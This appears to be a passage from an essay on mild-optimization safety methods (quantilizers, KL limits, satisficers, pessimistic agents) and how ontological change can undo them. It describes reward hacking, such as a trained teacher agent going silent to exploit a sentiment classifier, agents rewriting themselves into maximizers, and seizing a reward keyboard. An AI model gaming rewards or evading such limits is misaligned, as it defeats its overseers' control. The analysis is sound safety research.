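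Training such an imitator keeps the person's divergence from the imitator small, which ensures that the imitator gives a reasonable probability to whatever the person does. But the imitator can still give a non-negligible probability to things the person would never do. Suppose a person never deletes the backups, but the imitator assigns a 1% probability to deleting them. The divergence of the person from the imitator is only about 0.01. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person. A 0.1-quantilizer based on this imitator could delete the backups 10% of the time. Taylor's bound doesn't rule this out, because it holds only relative to the imitator.

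Past data can't always remove this uncertainty. For any hypothesis about the person, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event first happens, and then predicts completely different behaviour. For example, one hypothesis might be that a gardener always waters the greenhouse in the ordinary way, and another that she does so until the first day above 45°C, then tries to maximize the number of tomatoes by any means. Every cooler day supports both hypotheses equally. Only the prior favours the ordinary one, because the other takes longer to describe.

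Cohen and colleagues make this precise with *Solomonoff induction*, an idealized method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and halves the prior weight for each extra bit in the program that expresses it. Let *E* be an event that has just happened for the first time, and let *v* be any value below the highest that the agent could expect from then on. Their theorem implies that some policy has an expected value above *v* and a KL divergence from the imitator of less than

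*d* + *K*(*U*) + *K*(*E*) + *K*(*vξ*) bits.

*K*(*U*) is the length of the shortest program for the utility function, and *K*(*E*) is the length of the shortest program that recognizes the event. *ξ* is the probability that the Bayesian model gave to the whole history so far. The program that searches for a good policy needs the product *vξ* to determine when to stop, so the length of describing *vξ* counts too. The constant *d* covers the code for the search.

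The proof uses the gardener argument. It alters every hypothesis about the person by adding an instruction to search for a high-scoring policy and follow it once *E* has happened. If this instruction takes 20 extra bits, the altered hypotheses together have a weight of at least 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. Whatever the person is really like, the imitator must therefore assign high-scoring behaviour at least that much probability, and the agent can adopt it with no more than 20 bits of divergence.

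More training data barely helps. Some simple events stop being unprecedented, so those that remain take longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An agent can also save its KL allowance by imitating people until such an event occurs. In practice the wait may be very long, because the proof uses events such as reaching a time step whose number has a short description, and no real agent will reach a step like 10¹⁰⁰. Simple events that happen within an agent's lifetime are more worrying, such as the unprecedented road conditions that self-driving cars keep meeting.

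The theorem also affects quantilizers, because its proof limits the density ratio. With 20 extra bits, the high-scoring policy takes no sequence of actions more than about a million times as often as the imitator does. A quantilizer that selects from the top millionth of whole policies could therefore score as well on its own utility function as a near-maximizer. A 0.1-quantilizer is much safer. If the imitator gives this behaviour a probability of one in a million, the quantilizer raises it to at most one in 100,000. The risk would be serious only if the behaviour were very simple. With seven extra bits, the imitator would give it a probability of 1 in 128, which the quantilizer could raise to about 8%.

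It is hard to tell how many bits a realistic case would need. Cohen and colleagues call *d* small but give no number for it. A total of 1,000 bits would be a divergence of about 693 in natural logarithms, so the theorem wouldn't rule out that a strict limit works. However, developers often think about divergence per token, the small piece of text a language model produces at each step, while the theorem concerns the total over the agent's whole life. A model that diverges by only 0.001 per token reaches a total of 1,000 after a million tokens.

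A change of ontology might make this worse. An event such as "the first patient with a particular gene" has a much shorter description for a system that has the concept of a gene than for one that doesn't. In the idealized theory, changing the programming language changes description lengths by at most a constant. But when a learned system acquires a new concept, the descriptions of some switches in behaviour could plausibly become much shorter than they were when developers chose the limit.

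Cohen and colleagues show that limiting *total variation distance* instead of KL divergence is worse, even with a perfect model of the person. Total variation distance measures how much probability a policy moves from some actions to others. An agent with a total variation limit raises the probability of an action only if the action is optimal by its utility function, however rare the action is among people. A KL limit at least keeps an action impossible if it is impossible under the base policy.

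### A teacher who stops talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model. The model wrote a student's lines in a conversation, and an agent that started from the same model wrote the teacher's. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive it sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this score as its reward. Each conversation was 256 tokens long.

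The researchers first tried an ordinary KL penalty. Either the agent found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the agent learned nothing. They then built an agent that could not exceed a fixed total divergence per conversation. They trained three agents with a limit of 20 and four with a limit of 10, and discarded one of the four because it got much less reward than the others.

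The agents learned to say nothing. A student tends to stay silent when the teacher does, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. With a limit of 20, the agent used much of its allowance in the first few turns to establish the silence, and continuing it then used almost none. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more reward, into the 256 tokens. A limit of 10 was too tight for the agent to change the spacing, and it established the silence less reliably.

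Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared the teachers' behaviour in pairs of transcripts. It preferred them as follows:

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 20 v. base model | 11.3% v. 88.7% | 4.0% v. 96.0% |
| Limit of 10 v. base model | 15.3% v. 84.7% | 29.0% v. 71.0% |
| Limit of 20 v. limit of 10 | 17.7% v. 82.3% | 14.3% v. 85.7% |

Doubling the length of the conversation without raising the divergence limit left empty replies about as frequent with a limit of 10 and made them more frequent with a limit of 20. This happened even though the change halved the divergence allowed per token, which might seem to make the agent behave more normally. Once the agent had used the divergence needed to go silent, a longer conversation contained more silence.

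A divergence of 10 corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly doesn't respond to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the agent was further from real conversations than from the model of them. This inference rests on a guess about the training data, which they didn't measure.

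The experiment supports the claim that an agent can push an imitator into simple behaviour that people rarely show, but it doesn't test whether near-optimal behaviour is itself simple. Silence is simple, but not because it is optimal. The agents' limits were also much looser than an ordinary quantilizer's. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses once among whole conversations has a divergence of at most 2.3, and only a quantilizer with a fraction below about 1 in 22,000 could exceed 10.

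### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose using a *pessimistic* imitator as the base policy. The imitator keeps the most plausible hypotheses about the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7, and give the only alternative 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. The imitator takes the two actions with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.2. If any of these hypotheses implies that the person would never do something, the imitator never does it.

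As long as the true description of the person is among these hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. Designers can make it as likely as they want that the true description is included by keeping enough hypotheses. An agent that stays within a KL limit of the imitator then also stays within the same limit of the person. Similarly, if a quantilizer takes each action at most 1/*q* times as often as the pessimistic imitator, it also takes it at most 1/*q* times as often as the person, so Taylor's bound again holds relative to the person.

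The drawback is that the agent sometimes asks for help instead of acting. The cubed probability of asking, summed over all time steps, is finite, so the agent asks less and less often. It could still ask many times. If the probability at step *t* were 1/√*t*, the agent would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps. Nobody knows how to approximate the pessimistic imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it. They suggest that several separately trained models might stand in for the hypotheses, but they are reluctant to endorse this where a disaster is possible unless there is a strong argument that the models cover the relevant possibilities.

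In a follow-up, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) drop the requirement to stay close to human behaviour at every step. Their agent maximizes expected reward almost all the time, but hands control to a trusted mentor when a novel situation makes it expect a low reward.

An imitator that asks for help can correct its mistakes about what people would do, but it still copies their mistakes about the world. Every plausible hypothesis about the Vienna doctors would have predicted that they wouldn't disinfect their hands, so a pessimistic imitator would have had no reason to ask for help. It would have confidently copied them, and even if it had asked, a doctor would have given the same answer.

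### Three decisions in a row

Taylor's bound covers a single choice by a quantilizer. An agent that quantilizes again at every step can move much further from the base distribution. Suppose people take an available shortcut 10% of the time, independently at each step, and three shortcuts in a row are dangerous. People take all three once in 1,000 times. If the shortcut always ranks highest, a 0.1-quantilizer takes it at every step, and so always takes all three. Each shortcut becomes 10 times as likely, which is the most a 0.1-quantilizer allows in one choice, but the sequence becomes 1,000 times as likely.

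The agent could instead quantilize once over whole sequences, which keeps the ratio at 10, but it must then choose in advance how to respond to everything that might happen. Spreading the same limit over the steps makes each step less selective. Each would need *q* = 0.46 with three steps and *q* = 0.977 with 100, and the latter hardly differs from imitation.

According to MIRI's announcement, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Taylor considered a special case in which the games are independent and both utility and hidden harm add up across them, so the ratios don't multiply when total harm is calculated. For example, if an agent makes 100 unrelated deliveries, each with an expected harm of 1 under the base distribution, quantilizing each at 0.1 gives a total expected harm of at most 1,000, ten times the base distribution's total. The three shortcuts don't fit Taylor's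 special case because the danger comes from combining them.

The agent's earlier decisions also affect which situations it faces later, so a few slightly unusual steps can lead it to a situation that people never faced. There, the base distribution contains only a model's predictions of what people would have done, and quantilizing those predictions gives no guarantee relative to anything people actually did.

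### Limiting the time spent in each state

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, extended quantilization to finite *Markov decision processes*, in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. Every state has a known reward and an unknown, non-negative penalty. The designers know only that the expected penalty of a trusted policy *σ* is at most some number *η*. As in Taylor's adversarial version, the agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case result.

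Let *Z*(*s*) be the share of time a policy spends in state *s*, with later times counting for less. The value that a policy *π* guarantees is then

expected reward under *π* − *η* × max over *s* of *Z*_π(*s*)/*Z*_σ(*s*).

The last factor is the largest density ratio, for states instead of actions. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* describes a family of measures that connects this penalty to the more familiar KL divergence, which is the measure of order 1. The measure of infinite order is the logarithm of the largest density ratio.

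Suppose factory technicians spend 80% of their time at a bench, where the reward is 0, 19% in a workshop, where it is 6, and 1% at a furnace, where it is 10. Let *η* be 0.5. If an agent can divide its time freely, the best guarantee comes from spending 5% of its time at the furnace and 95% in the workshop. Both shares are 5 times the technicians', so the guaranteed value is 6.2 − 0.5 × 5 = 3.7. Copying the technicians guarantees 0.74. Always staying at the furnace earns 10, but the ratio of 100 lowers the guarantee to −40. The best policy is an ordinary quantilizer over states with *q* = 0.2. In most environments, the agent can't divide its time freely because it has to pass through some states to reach others.

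This version directly addresses agents that drift into unfamiliar states. If the trusted policy never visits a state, any policy that does has an infinite ratio and no guarantee, so the agent avoids that state. The calculation isn't much harder than ordinary optimization. Kosoy shows that linear programming can find the best guarantee in time polynomial in the size of the problem. With the usual form of discounting, the best policy need only depend on the current state, although it may have to choose at random.

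Kosoy assumes that the agent knows the states, the rewards and the transition probabilities, can always see which state it is in, and knows how often the trusted policy visits each state. The hidden cost must also belong to individual states and add up over time. These assumptions all depend on having the right set of states, and an ontological crisis replaces that set.

An outdated set of states can make the guarantee badly wrong. Suppose the factory model has a single state for being in the workshop, but the workshop sometimes has a gas leak. The technicians spend 0.1% of their time there with a leak, and this is the only source of hidden cost. If their expected cost is 0.5, the leak has a cost of 500. If the agent's way of working keeps the leak open, the agent can spend 95% of its time in the leaking workshop. The model still shows a ratio of 5 and an expected cost of at most 2.5, but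 the true ratio is 950 and the true expected cost is 475. A new ontology that separates the two states would reveal the error, so a change of ontology can also restore protection that a coarse model only seemed to give.

### People face new situations too

One reply to these worries is that people usually cope with unfamiliar situations by slowing down, taking advice and avoiding steps they can't reverse. A good model of human behaviour might learn these habits and apply them to situations that aren't in its data. In the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter argues that anybody who can extrapolate past rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too, but adds that normal behaviour isn't necessarily safe.

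Another commenter thinks that rewards extrapolate further, because a person can recognize that curing malaria is good even if the cure involves steps that no person would have taken. This is a fair point about ordinary novelty, but it is weaker for an ontological crisis, in which the reward may also have lost its meaning. A distribution over motor commands at least stays well defined. Another suggestion in the discussion is to check whether behaviour looks normal at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole. A summary of the silent teacher's lesson would look strange even though most of its tokens add little to the KL divergence.

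Designers can also re-estimate the base distribution, since the theorem only requires one that is safe now. If people learn which of the thousand actions are harmful and stop taking 49 of the 50 harmful ones, the base distribution's expected harm falls from 50 to about 1.05, and the bound at *q* = 0.1 falls from 500 to about 10.5.

The agent may do a lot of harm before that happens. At the bound, 100 decisions with the outdated base distribution cause 50,000 units of harm, as much as almost 4,800 decisions with the corrected one. People can be slow to change their habits. Most of the Vienna doctors' colleagues elsewhere resisted handwashing for years after the clinic's death rate fell. The new data also has to come from people who act without the agent's help. If they have begun to copy the agent, re-estimating the base distribution builds the agent's earlier selections into the new standard.

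A good goal can make up for an outdated base distribution. If the agent's utility function counts the harm that the new model reveals, all 50 harmful actions may fall outside the top 100, in which case the 0.1-quantilizer will avoid them even before anyone corrects the base distribution. A quantilizer that ranked the Vienna doctors' habits by how many mothers survived might have favoured the habits of the few who washed their hands. But this requires the goal to survive the change of ontology better than the trusted behaviour did.

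## Do satisficing and other limits on optimization protect as well, and do they last?

Quantilization limits how far an agent's behaviour can move from trusted behaviour. Other proposals limit how much utility an agent seeks, how much information goes into its choices, or how far it relies on its proxy. Each of these limits depends on a measurement, and an ontological crisis can change what that measurement refers to. An agent may also rewrite its own program when it adopts a new model of the world, so a limit helps afterwards only if the agent keeps it.

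### A threshold in the old goal's units

A satisficing agent accepts any option whose expected utility passes a threshold. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, describes an agent with a target of nine paperclips, which can stop once it is 90% sure it has made ten. A maximizer would keep making paperclips or recounting the ones it had.

A satisficer accepts any plan that meets its threshold, including extreme ones. As Arbital points out, an agent that needs a 0.95 probability of painting a car pink can also accept a plan with a probability of 0.99999999. Satisficing doesn't specify which acceptable plan the agent takes, and it has no base distribution, so the agent could always take a plan that people choose once in a million times. Even before any change of ontology, a satisficer lacks the bound on harm that a quantilizer has.

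After a change of ontology, the threshold may no longer make sense. Suppose a heating agent's target is "at least 20", meaning degrees Celsius, and its new model uses kelvins. Twenty kelvins is about −253°C, so every room passes and the agent does nothing. If the agent instead misreads a target of 293 kelvins as 293°C, no radiator can reach it. Satisficing also doesn't specify what to do when no option passes. The agent could stop, or it could act like a maximizer until it reaches the threshold, as one commenter on Armstrong's essay suggests. A conversion error could then make a mild agent heat the room as hard as it can.

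A quantilizer avoids this problem because there is always a top tenth of actions. In the corridor with the weak floor, a satisficer that wants a 90% chance of standing in the fourth cell has only one acceptable sequence of moves, so it does 16 units of damage, the same as a maximizer. A quantilizer with *q* = 1/8 does 8.

Designers could repair satisficing by having the agent sample from the base distribution until an action meets the utility threshold. This makes it a quantilizer whose *q* is the base probability of meeting the threshold. If 1,000 equally likely actions have utilities from 1 to 1,000, a threshold of 901 gives *q* = 0.1. But if an ontological crisis leaves only one action with a utility of at least 901, *q* falls to 0.001 and the limit on harm becomes 100 times looser, even though the threshold is the same. To prevent this, the agent would also need a rule such as imitating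 the base distribution whenever less than a tenth of it meets the threshold.

A satisficer can also accept long shots. A commenter on Armstrong's essay notes that a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of 10, which passes a target of nine. The diamond agent could make the same kind of choice after its crisis. If its target is one tonne and it gives the outer universe a probability of one in a trillion, a plan that would make a trillion tonnes there meets the target, even if it makes no diamonds here. Capping the utility at one tonne before averaging would rule out this plan, but the agent might then be unable to reach its target.

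### Ten bits of choice

One objection to quantilizers is that quantilizing does little more than restrict an agent's output. A *q*-quantilizer scores about as well on its goal as a perfect optimizer with log₂(1/*q*) bits of choice, which is 3.3 bits at *q* = 0.1 and about 10 bits at *q* = 0.001. If restricting a powerful agent's output isn't enough to make it safe, quantilizing shouldn't be enough either.

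The argument for this equivalence starts with a base distribution that generates plans by running random programs. A plan that takes *n* bits to describe then has a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ or more. A quantilizer with *q* = 2⁻ⁿ takes only plans that score at least as well as that plan, so it matches an optimizer with *n* bits of choice. The other direction uses a long numbered list of plans sampled from the base distribution. About one in 2ⁿ of them is in the top 2⁻ⁿ, so the first such plan probably has a number not far above 2ⁿ. Writing that number takes about *n* bits, so the optimizer can do about as well as the quantilizer by giving the plan's number on the list.

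However, two agents can score equally well and do very different amounts of harm. Suppose an agent at a dam has one bit of choice, to open the gates or keep them closed. The operators open them once in 1,000 decisions. After a mistranslation, the agent's goal ranks opening them first. A one-bit optimizer opens them every time, while a quantilizer with *q* = 1/2, which also has one bit of selection, opens them once in 500 decisions.

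A cap on bits alone therefore doesn't limit harm when the target is wrong. The cap helps if the options come from trusted behaviour. For example, if an agent must choose from 1,024 random samples of what people do, a disastrous plan that people choose once in a million times has only about a 0.1% chance of being among them. The objection still holds for a quantilizer whose base distribution is random programs, since nobody has a reason to think random programs are safe.

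Even when the base distribution is trusted, a KL limit protects less than quantilizing. It caps only the *average* number of bits, so very rare actions can still become common.

### Setting the strength from the proxy's error

Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, proposes calculating how hard an agent should optimize from how reliable its proxy is. The proxy is a probability distribution *φ* over the true utility *V*(*π*) of each policy *π*. Designers test it on examples that they didn't use in training, which gives them a limit *B* on its average error over ordinary policies:

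E[−log *φ*(*V*(*π*) | *π*)] ≤ *B*.

The error is large when *φ* gives the true utility a low probability density. Measured from its lowest possible value, the error is never negative and behaves like a hidden harm. An agent whose density ratio never exceeds 1/*q* then has an average error of at most *B*/*q*. Gillen's agent considers every utility function that satisfies this limit and picks the policy with the highest worst-case value.

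The result is often a quantilizer, but sometimes the agent also avoids the very top of the distribution because the estimates there are too noisy. This is one answer to Altair's question about cutting off the top.

The calculation is easier to follow with Taylor's limit on the average distance between proxy and true value. Suppose proxy scores range evenly from 0 to 1,000 and the average error is *k*. A quantilizer's guaranteed true value is then

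1,000 − 500*q* − *k*/*q*,

which is highest when *q* = √(*k*/500). A proxy that is 100 times more accurate justifies a fraction 10 times smaller.

This choice of *q* is only right if the error stays the same. Gillen's simplest way of getting the limit assumes that the test examples have the same distribution as the situations the agent will face, and *φ* doesn't change after deployment. If an ontological crisis raises the average error to 5, the guarantees change as follows:

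| Error before the crisis | *q* | Guaranteed value before | Guaranteed value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.045 | 955 | 866 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 990 | 495 |
| 0.002 | 0.002 | 998 | −1,501 |

Designers who knew that the error was now 5 would choose *q* = 0.1 and get a guarantee of 900. The agent whose proxy was best before the crisis ends up with the worst guarantee, because its designers had the most reason to let it optimize hard. These guarantees are for the worst case, and actual losses might be much smaller.

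A margin of safety helps if the crisis is mild. In toy examples, Gillen used a limit more than 10 times the actual error. That would cover a crisis that makes the error 10 times larger, but the error in the last row becomes 2,500 times larger.

It would be better to measure the error again using the translated goal. In the corridor, the wrong translation raised the average error from 1 to 3. With an error of 3, the best guarantee comes from *q* = 1, so the agent would go back to imitating its base distribution, as its designers would want. This works only if the test examples keep their meaning. Raw sensor recordings with people's scores attached probably would. But if the examples are labelled states of the old ontology, the agent has to translate them too, and using the same faulty map could make the error look unchanged.

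Gillen hopes uncertainty about values will be easier to learn than the values themselves. For example, the agent could simply become more uncertain as the world gets further from its training data. But that distance depends on the agent's ontology. A change of representation could make an ordinary room look very unfamiliar, so that the agent becomes needlessly cautious, or make a dangerous situation look familiar.

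One commenter on Gillen's post worries that developers will always be tempted to let an agent optimize slightly harder, and will notice the damage only after going too far. Gillen replies that a calculated *q* should be a little less tempting to change than one chosen by hand.

### Ten pieces of fruit

An *aspiration-based* agent aims for a range of outcomes instead of as much utility as possible. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that tracks several quantities and keeps their expected totals inside a target set. For example, it might have to buy 10 pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. Before acting, the agent calculates which totals are achievable. After each step, it sets a new target for the remaining steps so that it can still meet the original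 one.

The target has an upper limit as well as a lower one, so buying a thousand oranges is a failure. This could limit the damage from a mistranslation. If "orange" comes to mean a crate of 50 oranges, the agent buys at most 10 crates, whereas a maximizer would buy as many as it could. But the target limits how many items the agent buys, not how much harm each one does, so 10 might be far too many if "orange" came to refer to something poisonous.

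The guarantee also covers only *expected* totals. A 1% chance of buying 1,000 oranges gives the same expected number as buying 10 for certain. There are usually many ways to meet a target, and choosing among them at random could be dangerous if the unsafe ways aren't rare. Dima and colleagues suggest using additional safety criteria to choose among them.

The method assumes a known model of the task with finitely many states, all observable by the agent, and quantities whose definitions don't change. Computation grows only linearly with the number of possible transitions, so an agent could redo the calculation for a new model. It might then discover that its translated target is impossible and ask for help, but it has no similar way to discover that an achievable target is wrong.

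### Would a mild agent stay mild?

An ontological crisis could be when an agent is most likely to replace its planning program, since the old program may not run on the agent's new model of the world. LessWrong's page *Reflective stability* calls an agent *reflectively consistent* if it approves of building a successor that reasons as it does, and *reflectively stable* if it builds only successors of that kind. A satisficer is reflectively consistent because it approves of building another satisficer. It is not reflectively stable, because it may also approve of building a maximizer, whose results would meet its threshold too.

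Armstrong argues that this makes a self-improving satisficer about as dangerous as a maximizer. A maximizer gets at least as much expected utility as a satisficer with the same utility function. If the satisficer's own plan is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, its easiest way to pass the threshold is to become a maximizer, which then works out the plan.

Sometimes a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. In a commenter's example, Sally wants an expected nine paperclips and goes on a game show. She gets eight if she loses a coin toss, and a choice of nine or ten if she wins. As a satisficer she would accept nine, so her expected total is 8.5. As a maximizer she would choose ten, which raises the expected total to 9 and meets her target. Another commenter replies that if Sally chose a whole strategy in advance, she could plan to refuse the nine without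 rewriting herself. Armstrong takes this to mean that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximizer.

Another objection is that Armstrong's satisficer is badly designed. If its utility were 1 when the expected number of paperclips was between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise, it would have no reason to become a paperclip maximizer, because a maximizer would overshoot that range. Armstrong answers that this agent already maximizes a different, bounded utility function. The upper limit protects against a successor that makes endless paperclips, but it doesn't stop the agent from taking extreme measures to stay within the range.

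Whether quantilization lasts is more disputed. Arbital says that a quantilizer, unlike a satisficer, "isn't just as happy to rewrite itself as a maximizer" or to build a more powerful optimizer. But Demski and Garrabrant say that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds new agents.

I think both claims are right and conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a quantilizer imitates software engineers, and one in a million of their decisions is to build a dangerous maximizer. A 0.01-quantilizer makes that decision at most one time in 10,000, while a satisficer has no such limit. Now suppose that 2% of the programs the engineers write are planners, half of them mild and half of them maximizers. If the maximizers score highest on the agent's utility function, a 0.01-quantilizer always writes one. Quantilizing keeps rare ways of building a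 maximizer unlikely, as Arbital implies, but its ranking gives a mild successor no advantage, which is Demski and Garrabrant's point.

The second case may be closer to what happens in an ontological crisis. Engineers commonly write programs that take the highest-scoring option, and Arbital notes that at many steps in an agent's reasoning, this is as easy as picking a good option at random. Engineers' habits may therefore be a poor base distribution for an agent that has to rewrite its own planner.

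Even a small chance can matter if the change is permanent. An agent that builds a maximizer with probability 1 in 10,000 at each decision has about a 10% chance of building one within 1,000 decisions. The engineers' chance over the same period is about 0.1%.

### An agent with a reason to stay random

*Infrafunctions and robust optimization*, by Alex Appel (who writes as Diffractor), offers a way to make quantilization stable. An ordinary utility maximizer never gains by choosing at random, because a random mixture of plans is optimal only if every plan in it is. If a quantilizer judges a rewrite of itself by its utility function alone, it therefore has a reason to remove the random step.

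Appel's agent instead assumes that its utility function *U* is wrong in ways it can never discover. As in Taylor's adversarial version of the theorem, it plans for the worst utility function whose average distance from *U* under the base distribution is at most *ε*. This leads it to quantilize. Suppose two plans each score 10, are equally likely under the base distribution, and have an average error of at most 1. If the agent always takes the first plan, all the error could be in that plan, so it can be sure of only 8. If it tosses a coin, it can be sure of an expected score of 9. Removing the random step would therefore make the agent worse off by its own standard.

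Appel also proves that the agent can update its set of utility functions as it learns so that, by its original standard, following the updated set is always at least as good as switching to another goal. Strangely, the update depends on what the agent would have done in situations that never arose.

How hard the agent optimizes depends on its assumption about errors. If it assumes a limit on the average squared error, it raises the probability of high-scoring actions in proportion to how far they exceed a threshold. If it assumes a limit on the largest error, it becomes a maximizer among the actions that the base distribution allows. The theorem on updating doesn't ensure that the original assumption was correct.

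One commenter argues that the hard part is finding a base distribution that meets Appel's assumption, since simple ones don't clearly separate policies that create optimizers from those that don't. In the commenter's view, if the average error really is small, an ordinary quantilizer is already stable, because any policy that builds a disastrous optimizer must be very rare under the base distribution. In the example with planners, the commenter says, the engineers build a maximizer in one program out of 100, so their behaviour wasn't safe to begin with. Gillen agrees that quantilizers aren't always stable and suggests adding a penalty for gaining unexpected power.

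The theorem also covers only part of an ontological crisis. Appel defines utility over histories of actions and observations, which remain well defined when the agent's theories change. But designers who want diamonds must use a model of the world to decide which histories contain them. If that model is wrong, the agent can preserve a mistaken goal, along with an *ε* that is now too small.

### Actions, null actions and effort

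Mildness depends on concepts that a new ontology can change. Arbital describes a quantilizer as estimating outcomes relative to a *null action*, in which the agent does nothing in particular. A robot's null action might be to send no commands to its motors, but if the robot is holding a heavy box above someone's head, sending no commands could mean dropping it. An agent could also learn that another machine treats its silence as a signal to start, so staying silent would no longer count as doing nothing.

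The meaning of "action" can change too. De Blanc's agent keeps the same motor commands in both models of the corridor, but Demski and Garrabrant argue that agents that are part of the world lack well-defined input and output channels. An agent might discover that its power use affects the lights next door, which would make even thinking an action. If it gave itself a new arm, the old base distribution would contain no commands for it, so a quantilizer would either never use the arm or need new, untested probabilities.

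Designers could instead limit an agent's effort, but Arbital objects that a sufficiently clever agent under such a limit would build another AI to do the work, because that takes only a bounded amount of effort. A better limit would also count the optimization done by anything the agent builds. Designers would then have to decide what counts as an optimizer, which is hard because even a thermostat pushes part of the world towards a target. A change of ontology could also change what the limit covers. If it covers "my computer" and the agent's new model describes computation as spread across a network, the agent could use thousands of other machines without exceeding the limit.

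## Does conservatism help once the agent's representations have changed?

A conservative agent prefers options that are acceptable under every plausible reading of the world or its goal, and otherwise defers to people. This may help in an ontological crisis, because the agent doesn't have to rely on a single translation of its goal. But designers have to define what counts as cautious, and unless they do so in terms of sensor readings and motor commands, that definition may need translating along with the goal. An agent that prepares for the worst of the possibilities it considers may also have no protection if the truth isn't one of them.

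### The worst of the plausible worlds

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that learns from rewards. The agent considers many *world-models*, which are programs that predict its next observation and reward from its past actions and observations. It gives each model a probability and updates it on the evidence. At every step, it selects models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a fraction *β*. It then follows the policy whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest.

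Suppose three models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and *β* is 0.8. The agent keeps the first two. If one plan has expected rewards of 0.9 and 0.2 under those models, and another has 0.6 and 0.5, the agent takes the second plan because its worst case is 0.5 rather than 0.2.

An agent this cautious would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, such as a person, who can act on its behalf. At each step the agent randomly draws a world-model and a hypothesis about the mentor's behaviour from its beliefs. It asks the mentor to act if the mentor's expected reward under this draw exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every policy has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking falls towards zero.

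Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. The probability that the agent ever causes a given event for the first time by its own action is at most

(1 − *β*)/(*cw*),

where *w* is the probability that the agent first gave to the true world-model. The number *c* comes from the proof. Take the true model and alter it so that all rewards stop once the event happens. Until then, the two models make the same predictions, so no evidence can change the ratio of their probabilities, which is *c*. The true model's probability is unlikely ever to fall far below *w*, so the altered model probably stays among those the agent keeps if *β* is close enough to 1. Any action that causes the event then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent does something else, or asks the mentor if nothing else has a positive worst case.

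The required pessimism can be extreme. If *w* is 0.01 and *c* is 0.001, limiting the risk to 1% requires a *β* of 0.9999999. Letting the mentor act alone first would help, because the agent would learn from the results. If this raised the true model's probability to one half, a *β* of 0.999995 would be enough.

Designers don't need to describe the event or even be able to recognize it, as long as a program can check for it within the computing limits of the world-models. The theorem also defines events as sets of histories of actions, observations and rewards, which remain well defined through any change of physics. When this agent moves from classical to quantum physics, it just gives more probability to different programs.

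However, the theorem doesn't cover harm that has a precedent. The Vienna doctors had already gone from dissecting corpses to delivering babies, so an agent that did the same wouldn't have caused an unprecedented event.

The theorem also constrains only who takes the last step. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns twice the reward of tails. They prove that the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. An observer who tests the choices for bias will therefore eventually become 99% certain that the coin isn't fair, which would rarely happen if the mentor made every choice. Together, the two theorems imply that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably leaves the mentor to make the toss that brings the observer to 99%. If the event were a disaster instead, a mentor behaving normally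 could trigger it after the agent's earlier choices had led up to it.

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world-model is among those the agent considers. They regard this as harmless if the agent considers every computable model, but no real system can consider them all. Even a true model isn't enough when the goal is something other than reward. The diamond agent, for example, could satisfy the assumption by predicting its observations correctly and still pursue diamonds in the hypothetical outer universe.

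Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids this problem by pursuing a reward signal, which exposes it to the tampering that worried de Blanc. They argue informally that pessimism helps here too. Suppose that reward is whatever number somebody types on a certain keyboard in one plausible model, and how satisfied the operators are in another. Seizing the keyboard scores well in the first model and badly in the second, so its worst case is bad. Cohen and Hutter say that reassuring arguments of this kind need more rigour.

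Later work still relies on a mentor, and *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) illustrates why with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent faces two untried actions, one leading to permanent paradise and the other to permanent disaster, and has no evidence about which is which. Without help or further assumptions, no method can guarantee a good result. The paper's guarantee gets exponentially worse with the dimension of the space in which the method measures distances. Adding features to a model can add dimensions, so a richer ontology could make learning from a mentor much slower for a method of this kind.

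### Preserving the ability to do other things

An agent can be cautious without considering many models of the world. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes *attainable utility preservation*, which penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. The penalty is meant to discourage actions like breaking expensive equipment, which would interfere with many possible goals, probably including the one the designers should have specified.

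Designers choose a set of auxiliary reward functions *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on. Let *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) be the total reward by the *i*th function that the agent could still collect, with later rewards counting for less, if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that function as well as possible. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty for an action is

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|,

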